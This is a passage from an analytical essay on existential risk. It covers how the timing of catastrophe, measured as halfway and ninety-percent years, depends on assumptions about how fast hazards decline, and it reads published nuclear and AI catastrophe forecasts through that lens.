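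The two corrections are sound, but their size depends on Thorstad's assumption that the background risk stays constant. Under a constant risk, every rescued world is eventually lost, so a rescue only delays the catastrophe, by about five centuries on average at 20 percent per century. If the risk falls geometrically, some rescued worlds survive for good. That share is 24 percent after seven years in the high-risk example and 98 percent after four years in the low-risk one. Thorstad deliberately sets aside the possibility that the risk will soon fall to a permanently low level, and whether a brief early cut in risk has lasting value depends largely on that possibility.

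### Sandberg's case for cutting ongoing risks early

Philosophers who study extinction distinguish state risks from transition risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, lasts as long as the world remains in a certain condition. A transition risk comes with a particular change, such as the first use of a technology that could destroy its inventors. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, uses survival curves to show that the two require different timing.

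Sandberg plots the logarithm of the survival probability against time. Under a constant state risk, this is a straight line sloping downwards, and its steepness is the hazard. Reducing the hazard makes the line less steep from that date on. An early reduction leaves the line higher at every later date than the same reduction made later, so a late reduction has to be larger to catch up.

Suppose the yearly risk is 2 percent. Cutting it to 1 percent immediately gives a 36.6 percent chance of surviving a hundred years. Making the same cut after twenty years gives 29.9 percent. People who wait twenty years would have to cut the risk to about 0.75 percent to have the same chance of survival as those who cut it to 1 percent immediately.

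When the hazard is falling, the benefit lost by waiting is related to how much of the eventual probability has already accrued. In the low-risk example, permanently halving the hazard from year 5 lowers the eventual probability to 3.91 percent, compared with 2.47 percent if the halving starts immediately. The delay loses 59 percent of the benefit, almost exactly the share of the eventual probability that accrued during the wait. In the high-risk example, a halving that starts in year 8 lowers the eventual probability to 73.7 percent instead of 63.7 percent, which loses 43 percent of the benefit. So when the total risk is low, an early halfway year shows how quickly the benefit of a lasting cut shrinks with delay, though not how large that benefit would be.

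A transition risk appears on Sandberg's plot as a sudden vertical drop. If the transition doesn't affect the later hazard, the line ends up lower by the same amount whether the drop comes early or late, so the date makes no difference to the chance of long-run survival.

A later halfway year may mean only that a risk was postponed, not that it was reduced. Adding a single transition with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to Garwin's path raises the eventual probability to 14.4 percent, whenever the transition happens. But the halfway year is the year of the transition, whether that is year 1 or year 30.

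Sandberg concludes that people may want to put such transitions off indefinitely, since a transition that never happens carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar result for technologies that are dangerous only while people are developing them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, but stopping before the dangerous ones lowers it.

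The conclusion changes when a risky transition would make the world safer afterwards. Sandberg says people should then want it earlier, unless haste makes the transition itself more dangerous. For example, a transition might carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe but remove all the remaining hazard if it succeeded. In the high-risk example, making the transition at once gives a total risk of 10 percent. Waiting seven years raises the total to 52 percent, because the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is nearly half. After about 57 years without a catastrophe, the remaining risk drops below 10 percent and the transition is no longer worth making. On Garwin's path it would never be worth making, since the risk it removes is under 5 percent from the start.

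Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend this reasoning to technological progress as a whole. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. In their main simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and still rising, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead moves the world to a more dangerous level but raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years of exposure. If the hazard is already falling, moving through the same levels twice as fast changes a reduction factor of 0.95 to about 0.9, which is the faster decline in the two-policy comparison. The faster decline brings the halfway year forward and makes the world safer.

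The argument holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, independent of technology. Speeding up the technology alone can then make the cumulative hazard infinite, which turns an avoidable catastrophe into a certain one. The abstract of their December 2025 revision is more guarded than the earlier draft. They write there that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, so growth could still be too fast.

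### Why the date matters even when the total does not

The analysis so far counts an action as a success only if it lowers the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, so it gives no value to merely postponing the catastrophe. Most people would value a delay, since they would much rather have a nuclear war in forty years than in four.

Life expectancy captures part of what the eventual probability leaves out. A civilization's life expectancy, like a person's, is the area under its survival curve. If the risk falls geometrically, this area is infinite, because the civilization has some chance of surviving forever (assuming nothing else ends it). But when two such paths have the same eventual probability of catastrophe, the difference between their areas is finite. It equals that probability multiplied by the difference between their average catastrophe dates, given that the catastrophe happens.

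In the high-risk example, changing the reduction factor from 0.9 to 0.8986 gives the faster-decline policy an eventual probability of 63.7 percent, the same as halving the starting risk. If the catastrophe happens, it comes after 7.1 years on average with the faster decline and 14.8 years with the lower starting risk. Averaged over all outcomes, including those with no catastrophe, the lower starting risk adds about 4.9 years of survival. So the two policies are equally good for the very long run, but people alive today have reason to prefer the one that lowers the risk now.

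By the same rule, delaying the whole schedule by ten years gives ten extra years to each world that has the catastrophe and changes nothing for the others. The average gain is 8.7 years in the high-risk example and about half a year in the low-risk one. On Garwin's path, delaying the 10 percent transition from year 1 to year 30 gains about 2.8 years on average but doesn't change the chance of long-run survival.

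Long-run survival and life expectancy can even favour opposite policies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case in which catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of development. A civilization that stops at a primitive and fairly safe level of technology may then last far longer than one that moves quickly to a more dangerous level and stays there. Faster development can't raise the eventual probability of catastrophe, which is already one, but it can make the catastrophe happen much sooner on average.

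## What happens if the risk stops falling, or if we do not know how fast it falls?

Every halfway year so far rests on the assumption that the yearly risk keeps changing by the same fraction forever. On Garwin's path, the chance of a nuclear war in year 101 would be about 1 in 490 billion, a number nobody could have evidence for. That lack of evidence matters even though almost all of the risk on that path comes in the first two decades, because the halfway year depends on the eventual probability, which depends on the risk in every future year.

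### A lasting risk of one in ten thousand

Some of the hazard may never go away, perhaps because some states will always keep a few weapons. If we add a constant hazard of 0.01 percent a year to Garwin's path, the total is 1.01 percent in year 1 and 0.81 percent in year 2, and it keeps falling towards 0.01 percent. From year 22 onwards, the constant part is larger than the falling part.

People alive today would hardly notice the difference. The accrued probability after ten years is 4.47 percent instead of 4.38, and after thirty years it is 5.17 percent instead of 4.88. But a lasting hazard has an infinite sum, so the eventual probability is now one, and the halfway year is the year by which half of all worlds have had the war. About 95.1 percent of worlds get through the early danger, and the survivors then dwindle by 0.01 percent a year. The halfway point comes when

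0.951 × e^(−0.0001n) = 0.5,

which gives an n of about 6,430. The halfway year has moved from 4 to about 6,430, and the ninety-percent year from 11 to about 22,500.

A smaller lasting hazard makes the halfway year later. If the hazard is one in a million a year, the halfway year is about 643,000, and if it is one in a billion, about 643 million. If the hazard is exactly zero, the halfway year is year 4 again. Two forecasters whose yearly risks never differ by more than one in a billion can therefore report halfway years of 4 and 643 million without either making a mistake.

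The same lasting hazard affects the halfway year less in the high-risk example, moving it only from 7 to 8, because the falling hazard alone causes the catastrophe in 87.2 percent of worlds. The ninety-percent year jumps from 27 to about 2,490, because the falling hazard alone never reaches ninety percent of worlds. So a percentile changes little under a small lasting hazard only if the falling hazard alone would reach that share of all worlds.

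### Declines that are too slow

A hazard can also fall toward zero and still have an infinite sum. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent divided by the year number, so it is 1 percent in year 1, 0.5 percent in year 2 and 0.01 percent in year 100. Years 101 to 200 are each about half as dangerous as years 51 to 100, but there are twice as many of them, so each doubling of the elapsed time adds roughly the same hazard, 0.01 × ln 2. Half of all worlds have had the catastrophe once the accumulated hazard reaches ln 2, which takes about 100 doublings, or roughly 2¹⁰⁰ years. The exact product gives 7 × 10²⁹ years, a little over half of that, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

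If the risk falls slightly faster, the yearly risks have a finite sum but a very long tail. When the divisor is the year number raised to the power 1.1, the eventual probability is about 10 percent. Half of that accrues by about year 440, but ninety percent takes about 3.5 billion years.

Another slow decline is the one that Avenhaus and colleagues analysed, with yearly cuts that shrink. For example, people might cut the hazard by 20 percent after the first year, by 18 percent after the second and by 16.2 percent after the third, with each cut nine-tenths the size of the last. This could happen if governments adopt the easiest safety measures first. The hazard then approaches

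0.01 × (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.18)(1 − 0.162) ⋯

The product has the same form as the survival probability under a geometric decline, with a starting risk of 20 percent and a reduction factor of 0.9. The hazard therefore stays above zero, as the survival probability does on Garwin's path, and levels off at about 0.12 percent a year.

| Hazard | Accrued by year 10 | Accrued by year 100 | Eventual probability | Halfway year | Ninety-percent year |
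|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, falling by 20% a year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4 | 11 |
| The same, plus a lasting 0.01% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 100% | about 6,430 | about 22,500 |
| 1%, with yearly cuts that shrink from 20% | 5.0% | 15.7% | 100% | about 530 | about 1,870 |
| 1% divided by the year number | 2.9% | 5.1% | 100% | about 7 × 10²⁹ | about 6 × 10⁹⁹ |
| 1% divided by the year number to the power 1.1 | 2.7% | 4.2% | 10.1% | about 440 | about 3.5 billion |
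| 1% divided by the square of the year number | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1 | 6 |

Four of these six paths accrue a 4 to 6 percent probability of catastrophe in the first century, yet their halfway points range from year 4 to year 7 × 10²⁹. We could not tell these four apart using any evidence from the next hundred years, especially since we can observe only one world.

### Counting only up to a horizon

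A forecaster can avoid the problem by measuring shares of the probability up to a stated year T. The year for share q is then the smallest n for which

F(n) ≥ q · F(T).

With q = 0.5, this is the median date of the catastrophe, given that it happens by year T. It exists whenever the hazard is above zero at some point before T. The next table applies it to Garwin's path with the lasting 0.01 percent.

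| Horizon | Accrued by the horizon | Halfway year | Ninety-percent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5.4% | 4 | 15 |
| 100 years | 5.8% | 4 | 39 |
| 1,000 years | 13.9% | 222 | 840 |
| 10,000 years | 65.0% | 3,430 | 8,296 |
| None | 100% | about 6,430 | about 22,500 |

For a plan that covers the next 50 or 100 years, the halfway year is 4 again, and we don't need to assume anything about the risk in the year 5000. But the ninety-percent year depends on the horizon. It more than doubles when the horizon moves from 50 to 100 years, even though the hazard is the same.

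When the risk is small and constant, the timing percentiles depend almost completely on the horizon. At 0.01 percent a year, the halfway year is 50 for a horizon of one century and 100 for two. On Garwin's original path, by contrast, every horizon of thirty years or more puts the halfway point at year 4 and the ninety percent point at year 11. One can quickly check how much the horizon matters for a given path by recalculating with a horizon ten times as long. Published forecasts are affected too, since an end date in the question sets a horizon whether or not the forecaster wanted one.

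### Uncertainty about the rate of decline

A forecaster may be sure that the risk falls geometrically but not know how fast. Suppose the starting risk is 1 percent and the forecaster thinks the reduction factor is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.98. The accrued probability at any time is then the average of its values in the two cases.

| | Eventual probability | Halfway year | Ninety-percent year |
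|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction factor 0.8 | 4.9% | 4 | 11 |
| Reduction factor 0.98 | 39.4% | 29 | 103 |
| Equal credence in each | 22.2% | 24 | 97 |
| Average reduction factor, 0.89 | 8.7% | 6 | 20 |

The halfway year for the mixture is close to that of the slow case. The catastrophe eventually happens in about 5 of every 100 worlds with the fast decline and about 39 of every 100 with the slow decline. So 89 percent of the catastrophes happen in slow worlds, and their dates largely determine the percentiles. Averaging the reduction factors before doing the calculation is a bad mistake here, because it gives less than half of the correct eventual probability and a halfway year of 6. A forecaster with only 10 percent credence in the slow decline still gets a halfway year of 8 and a ninety-percent year of 68.

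Doubt about whether the risk falls to zero has an even larger effect. If a forecaster accepts Garwin's path but gives 5 percent credence to the lasting annual risk of 0.01 percent, the halfway year is 19. At 6 percent credence it is about 740, and at 10 percent about 2,780. The early danger contributes 4.89 percentage points either way. If the lasting risk exists, it eventually causes the catastrophe in nearly every case where the early danger did not, so 6 percent credence in it adds about 5.7 points. More than half of the total probability then comes late, which is why the halfway year jumps.

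Economists found a similar effect when choosing a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. If the true rate is constant but unknown, the scenarios with high rates soon count for almost nothing, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest plausible one. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) credit the economist Martin Weitzman with the proof. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a different way of averaging gives the opposite result for money, which started a long debate. Survival probabilities don't allow that choice, because the probability of surviving to year n is its average over the possible hazards.

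*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives a case where this matters. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. At a constant rate, that leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to 0.1 and 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18 percent. Half the eventual risk then accrues in about 1,800 years, compared with about 690 if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and 6,930 if it is 0.01 percent.

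A small risk that certainly exists also differs from a larger one that may not exist. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about long-term risk, makes this point about the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody might switch off. A 10 percent credence in a lasting hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives the same risk in year 1 as a certain, lasting hazard of 0.01 percent a year. But the eventual probability is 10 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second, and half of it has accrued after about 690 years in the first case and 6,930 in the second.

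### What quiet years teach

As years pass without a catastrophe, the forecaster should shift credence towards the safer hypotheses, in proportion to how well each predicted survival. If the initial credence in the slow decline is w, then after n quiet years it is

w · S_slow(n) / [w · S_slow(n) + (1 − w) · S_fast(n)].

In the mixture of 0.8 and 0.98, we learn little this way. After 24 years without a catastrophe, the credence in the slow decline has fallen only from 50 to 46 percent. It never falls below 39 percent, because a catastrophe is unlikely even if the decline is slow. At the 24-year mark, almost all the remaining risk comes from the slow case, so half of it will take another 31 years to accrue.

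Learning has a much larger effect when the hypotheses differ more. Suppose the yearly risk is constant, but the forecaster gives equal credence to 10 percent and 0.1 percent. The forecast for year 1 is 5.05 percent. After fifty quiet years it is 0.15 percent, because a world with a 10 percent risk would almost certainly have had the catastrophe by then. The forecast has fallen by a factor of 33, although the hazard is constant under both hypotheses. Zhao saw the same kind of false decline with simulated AI agents, and traces the point to work by the demographer James Vaupel and others in 1979.

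*Survival Times and Probabilities*, a mathematical note prompted by a question about how long a web service will last, treats the case where any constant hazard is possible. It starts from a flat prior, which favours no hazard rate a over any other. The chance of surviving y years at rate a is e^(−ay), so after y quiet years the credence in each rate is proportional to that, and the average rate is 1/y. Averaging the chance of surviving x more years over all the rates gives

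y/(y + x).

The median further wait therefore equals the time already survived. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, which makes 77 years without a nuclear war between nuclear powers by 2026. The formula gives an even chance of at least another 77 years without one, and a one-in-ten chance of at least another 693. The forecaster's yearly risk is one divided by the number of years elapsed, so it is now about 1.3 percent and will be half that if the next 77 years also pass without such a war. This risk falls too slowly to have a finite sum, so the eventual probability of war is one.

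This result depends heavily on the flat prior. An exponential prior that favours low rates gives the same result as a flat prior would if the world had already survived some extra years.

Learning can bring the eventual probability below one if the danger might not exist. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote of such cases that "there is only one 'trial'", meaning that the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. If a forecaster gives equal credence to a constant 1 percent yearly risk and to no risk, the eventual probability is 50 percent, and half of it has accrued by year 69. The forecaster's hazard starts at 0.5 percent and drops to 0.27 percent after a century without a catastrophe and to 0.05 percent after three. In the long run it declines geometrically, by 1 percent of its value each year, even though the true hazard stays constant at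 1 percent if the danger is real and at zero if it is not.

So a falling forecast is poor evidence that safety policies are working. The reduction factor is also a misleading target for policy, because a government can't make the world safer by speeding up a decline that comes only from learning.

### Will existential risk fall?

An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which a technological civilization is safe if it survives. If humanity is in such a period, the risk of such a catastrophe may soon drop to almost nothing.

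In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) asks for an argument that the risk will fall. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Appeals to growing wisdom are too vague to answer this, and Thorstad thinks the familiar kinds of progress would reduce the risk too little. For example, a government for all of humanity would represent at most twenty times as many people as one that now represents 5 percent of it, but the risk would need to fall by far more than a factor of twenty. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 and the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000.

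Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which later became his paper with Trammell. In the model, as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. If they spend optimally, and safety work is effective enough relative to the dangers of consumption, the hazard falls exponentially. This is the only argument in the dispute that predicts something like Garwin's geometric decline.

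Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Countries also have reason to leave spending on safety to others. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a separate critique, adds that survival in the model depends on two assumed parameters with little empirical evidence behind them. These objections don't show that the risk will stay high, but they mean that its steady decline is still an assumption.

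Thorstad also shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on how long the perilous period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during that period and 0.1 percent per century afterward, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. (The text gives 160 for the first case, but the formula and Thorstad's table give 16.) The published version, *High risk, low reward*, compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces it for a year has less reason to, because they will almost certainly die anyway.

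*The discount rate is not zero* estimates a lasting hazard of about 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure added to Garwin's path above. It argues that the hazard persists because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes cheaper and easier to get. A commenter adds that the danger grows with the number of actors, so a level of safety that is acceptable with 10 high-security biological laboratories may not be acceptable with 100.

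Carl Shulman, a researcher on long-term risk, replied to the post that the hazard will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. Cheap detection and sterilization would stop engineered diseases, and local production would let damaged economies regrow. Above all, AI systems that reliably serve human aims could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The world would move from one arrangement to another until it settled into a stable one. Shulman thinks the chance of this is above 50 percent and puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as the end of a simulation.

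*What is existential security* describes a less ambitious way for the risk to fall. Institutions and knowledge built in one century can protect later ones, so constant effort could make the risk fall over time. The risk could also fall because there may be a limited stock of dangerous technologies to discover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now argue that faster technological development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner, as well as by making people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

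The two sides barely address each other's views on the central point, whether AI might end the time of perils. Thorstad sets that possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper, while Shulman relies heavily on it. When Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked for a proper reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to Shulman's comment. Trammell answered that others had refuted Thorstad's important arguments before Thorstad made them, but Trammell's worked example concerned a different paper and the value of asteroid monitoring. Neither reply gave evidence of how fast the hazard will fall.

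Shulman has a good point about the burden of proof. To conclude that the expected future is short, a sceptic needs to be almost certain that no safe state is attainable, because even a modest chance of reaching one makes the expected future long. Thorstad reasonably asks for an argument that the risk will fall, but the lack of a convincing one doesn't justify near-certainty that it will stay high.

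The disagreement affects the halfway year quite differently. The table is based on an assumed risk of 20 percent per century, spread evenly over time, that either ends after 200 years or continues forever.

| Credence that the risk ends after 200 years | Eventual probability | Halfway year | Ninety-percent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 89 | 176 |
| 90% | 42% | 107 | 385 |
| 50% | 68% | 187 | 895 |
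| 10% | 94% | 294 | 1,015 |
| 0% | 100% | 311 | 1,032 |

If the risk never falls, the halfway year is 311, which is a true half-life. Raising the credence in eventual safety from zero to 10 percent moves the halfway year by only 17 years, even though it makes the expected length of the future infinite. For someone confident that the danger will end, the halfway year is 89, because there are no late catastrophes to push it later.

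These figures assume that the later risk is exactly zero. If it were Shulman's one in a million per century, the halfway year for the top row would be about 25 million with no time limit, but counting only the first 10,000 years would leave it at 89. If the later risk were 0.1 percent per century, the halfway year would be about 24,900 with no time limit and 106 with the 10,000-year limit.

More data may not help much in choosing between such models. Sepulveda-Jimenez used three kinds of hazard model and the same survey of expert forecasts to estimate the probability that civilization collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. The median estimates ranged from about 1 to about 49 percent, and the choice of model accounted for nearly all of that range.

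## What do published forecasts of catastrophe show when read this way?

Published forecasts rarely state a yearly hazard or a reduction factor. They usually give the probability that a catastrophe will have happened by each of a few dates, which is the accrued probability. Two such figures are enough to find the average yearly hazard between their dates. If the accrued probability is F₁ at time t₁ and F₂ at a later time t₂, that average is

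ln[(1 − F₁)/(1 − F₂)] / (t₂ − t₁).

For small probabilities, this is nearly the same as subtracting the first from the second and dividing by the number of years.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. The participants worked in teams, tried to persuade each other, and could revise their answers until 31 October. They estimated the probability that, by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100, nuclear weapons would have killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. They also answered this question for AI, and Hadshar reports the answers together with those for natural causes. The hazards in the table are averages calculated from the medians.

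| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2031–2050 | Yearly hazard 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
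| Natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |

The nuclear hazard is roughly level until 2050 and somewhat lower afterwards. The AI hazard rises after 2030, about thirtyfold in the superforecasters' forecasts and nearly sixfold in the experts', and then declines a little.

I would not read much into the smaller changes. The danger from natural events like asteroids and volcanoes should be about the same every year, yet the medians imply that it doubles after 2030. If the medians can produce that doubling, a fall of a third in the nuclear hazard could easily be an artefact too. A group's medians for 2030 and 2100 can also come from different people, so these hazards may not match anyone's actual forecast. The organisers also rewarded forecasts for dates after 2030 differently, by how well participants predicted each other's answers, so the scoring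 rule changes at the same date as the AI hazard.

Very small probabilities seem especially unreliable. The superforecasters' median probabilities of human extinction through nuclear weapons were 0.001 percent by 2030, 0.01 percent by 2050 and 0.074 percent by 2100. These imply that the yearly hazard of extinction is ten times as high after 2050 as before 2031, although the yearly hazard of a nuclear catastrophe is lower in the later period. For both to be right, the share of nuclear catastrophes that end in extinction would have to rise from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 34. The same group expected the world's stock of warheads to grow by only about 6 percent between 2024 and 2040, which can hardly explain that rise.

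Other groups did expect the nuclear hazard to fall. For experts in other fields, it is 0.17 percent a year until 2030, then 0.13, then 0.09. A parallel survey of 478 college graduates gave medians of 4, 6 and 10 percent, which imply a hazard of 0.50 percent a year, then 0.11, then 0.09. The graduates expected 40 percent of the century's nuclear risk to come in the first eight years. One tournament team described a disagreement between members who spread the risk evenly over time and members who thought the period up to the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous, with Russia at war in Ukraine.

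### What can three dates establish?

Forecasts for three dates can be enough to show that forecasters did not expect the hazard to decline steeply. If the nuclear hazard fell by 20 percent a year, as in Garwin's example, about 84 percent of the century's risk would come before the end of 2030, whereas the superforecasters put an eighth of the risk in that period.

The published forecasts can't confirm a gentle decline. A hazard that starts at about 0.075 percent a year and falls by 1 percent of its value each year matches the superforecasters' nuclear figures for 2050 and 2100 exactly, and gives 0.59 percent for 2030, where their median was 0.5. But a constant hazard that reaches the same 4 percent by 2100 gives 0.43 percent for 2030 and 1.46 percent for 2050. The 2050 figure is a fifth below the median, but that error is too small to reject a constant hazard, given how far the forecasts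 in the natural row are from one.

The dates also leave the halfway year very uncertain, because the same published medians fit different assumptions about the hazard between and after those dates. If only the risk up to 2100 counts, 46 percent of it has accrued by the end of 2050, so the halfway year is between 2051 and 2100. It is 2054 if the hazard is even over those fifty years. If risk after 2100 also counts and the hazard keeps falling by 1 percent a year, the eventual probability is 7.3 percent and the halfway year is 2090. If the hazard instead stays at the last interval's 0.045 percent a year, the eventual probability is 100 percent and the halfway year is about 3560.

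A geometric decline fitted to only two dates can look convincing and still be wrong. In the tournament, 37 superforecasters also estimated when a nuclear weapon would next kill more than 1,000 people. Their median probabilities were 1.5 percent by the end of 2024 and 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the hazard falls from 0.70 to 0.43 percent a year. A geometric decline through those points falls by about 12 percent a year, with an eventual probability of 6.2 percent and a halfway year of 2028. But the full group of superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If both are right, then given that an attack killing more than 1,000 people ever happens, there is a nearly two-thirds chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity this century. The corresponding chance by 2030 is one eighth. The superforecasters much more likely expected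 a few dangerous years followed by a lower, lasting risk.

Some forecasts give only a yearly probability, with no dates. Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, reported an estimate of 0.092 percent a year for a nuclear exchange that kills more than 10 million people, from a survey of 117 experts and 43 superforecasters. Persbo converted this to a 1-in-20 chance by 2100, but at a constant hazard it is closer to 1 in 15, or 6.8 percent. If the hazard fell by 1 percent a year, the chance would be 4.8 percent, and if it fell by 20 percent a year, under half a percent. The survey figure is compatible with all of these trends, so the timing depends entirely on which one the reader assumes.

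### Have forecasts changed since 2022?

The tournament's AI forecasts are now old, and events have already contradicted some of the assumptions behind them. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts on 38 of the short-term questions with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. People who expected AI to develop slowly may well have expected its dangers too late. This doesn't show whose estimate of the total risk to believe, though, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk.

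In May and June 2026, the institute asked a new panel about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity and the same three dates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2031–2050 | Yearly hazard 2051–2100 |
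|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The halfway year is 2050 in both scenarios if only the risk up to 2100 counts, although the rapid one is five times as dangerous. (Round numbers probably help here. People who settle on 5 percent and 10 percent will produce an exact half whether or not they thought about timing.)

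Among these AI forecasts, the rapid scenario comes closest to a geometric decline. A hazard that falls by 1.8 percent a year fits the 2050 and 2100 figures and gives 1.1 percent for 2030, close to the median answer of 1 percent. The slow scenario doesn't fit a geometric decline, because its hazard more than doubles after 2030 before it falls. So the experts' answers imply a hazard that falls from the start only if the dangerous technology arrives almost immediately.

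### Timing percentiles in use

Experts in the same survey gave timing percentiles directly for a smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035. That makes 2035 a halfway year in the sense used here, assuming that "if one occurs" means "if one occurs by the end of 2050."

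A constant hazard of 3.9 percent a year would give the same 62 percent by 2050 and the same halfway year, 2035. As in the high-risk example, the halfway year comes early, nine years into a 24-year period, because the total is high. It therefore doesn't show that the danger is greatest now and will then fade. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the hazard rises at first, from about 3 percent a year up to 2031 to about 5 percent over the next four years, then falls to 4 percent.

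A summary can easily leave out the condition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute used the same two-step format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the quartiles for the date are 2039, 2050 and 2065. The summary's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without stating the condition. After including the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent around 2057.

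The forecasting group Samotsvety published a similar pair of figures in 2024. One of its forecasters cited the prediction site Metaculus for a 5 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and added that half of that probability falls by 2035. That is 2.5 percent from 2024 to 2035 and another 2.5 percent over the following 65 years, so the average hazard drops from about 0.23 to 0.04 percent a year. The tournament's AI medians give halfway years of 2057 for the experts and 2062 for the superforecasters, if the hazard is even within each interval. The Metaculus total lies between those two groups' totals, but its halfway year is more than two decades earlier than either of theirs.

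Neither figure shows how unsure the forecasters were. Samotsvety's members gave probabilities from 1 to 40 percent on a related question, whether AI would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. One admitted to going back and forth between 0.2 and 20 percent.

In 2020, users of an online forum drew probability curves for when an existential catastrophe might happen. The average of the first eight curves put 19.3 percent of the probability before 2120, with 2040 as the most dangerous year. At least two people multiplied their AGI forecast by about one half, their rough chance that AGI would turn out badly, which produces a hazard that rises for some time and then falls. The drawing tool put "after 2120" and "never" in the same bin, so the average curve's halfway point can be calculated only for the risk before 2120. One of the people who started from an AGI forecast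 dated the catastrophe to when it becomes too late to prevent, rather than when people die, which would make any halfway year earlier without changing the danger.

### When another catastrophe could come first

People who ask when AGI will arrive often add "if no other catastrophe happens first". *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (Garrabrant, 2018) argues that this phrase changes the answer in a way few people intend. In the post's example, Alice thinks that AGI would arrive at a uniformly random time in the next 100 years if nothing else could go wrong. She also thinks that, if not for AGI, a civilization-ending nuclear war would come at an independent, uniformly random time in the same century. Whichever happens first prevents the other.

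Without the war, Alice's median date for AGI is 50 years away. To condition on no earlier war, she has to keep only the futures in which AGI comes first. A future with AGI in year 10 survives this filter 90 percent of the time, because the war comes later in 90 percent of cases. A future with AGI in year 90 survives it only 10 percent of the time. The early dates therefore have too much weight, and Garrabrant says the median drops to 33 years. (That is actually the average. If t is the elapsed fraction of the century, the share of the remaining futures in which AGI has arrived is 1 − (1 − t)², which reaches one half after 29 years. The mistake makes the effect look smaller than it is.)

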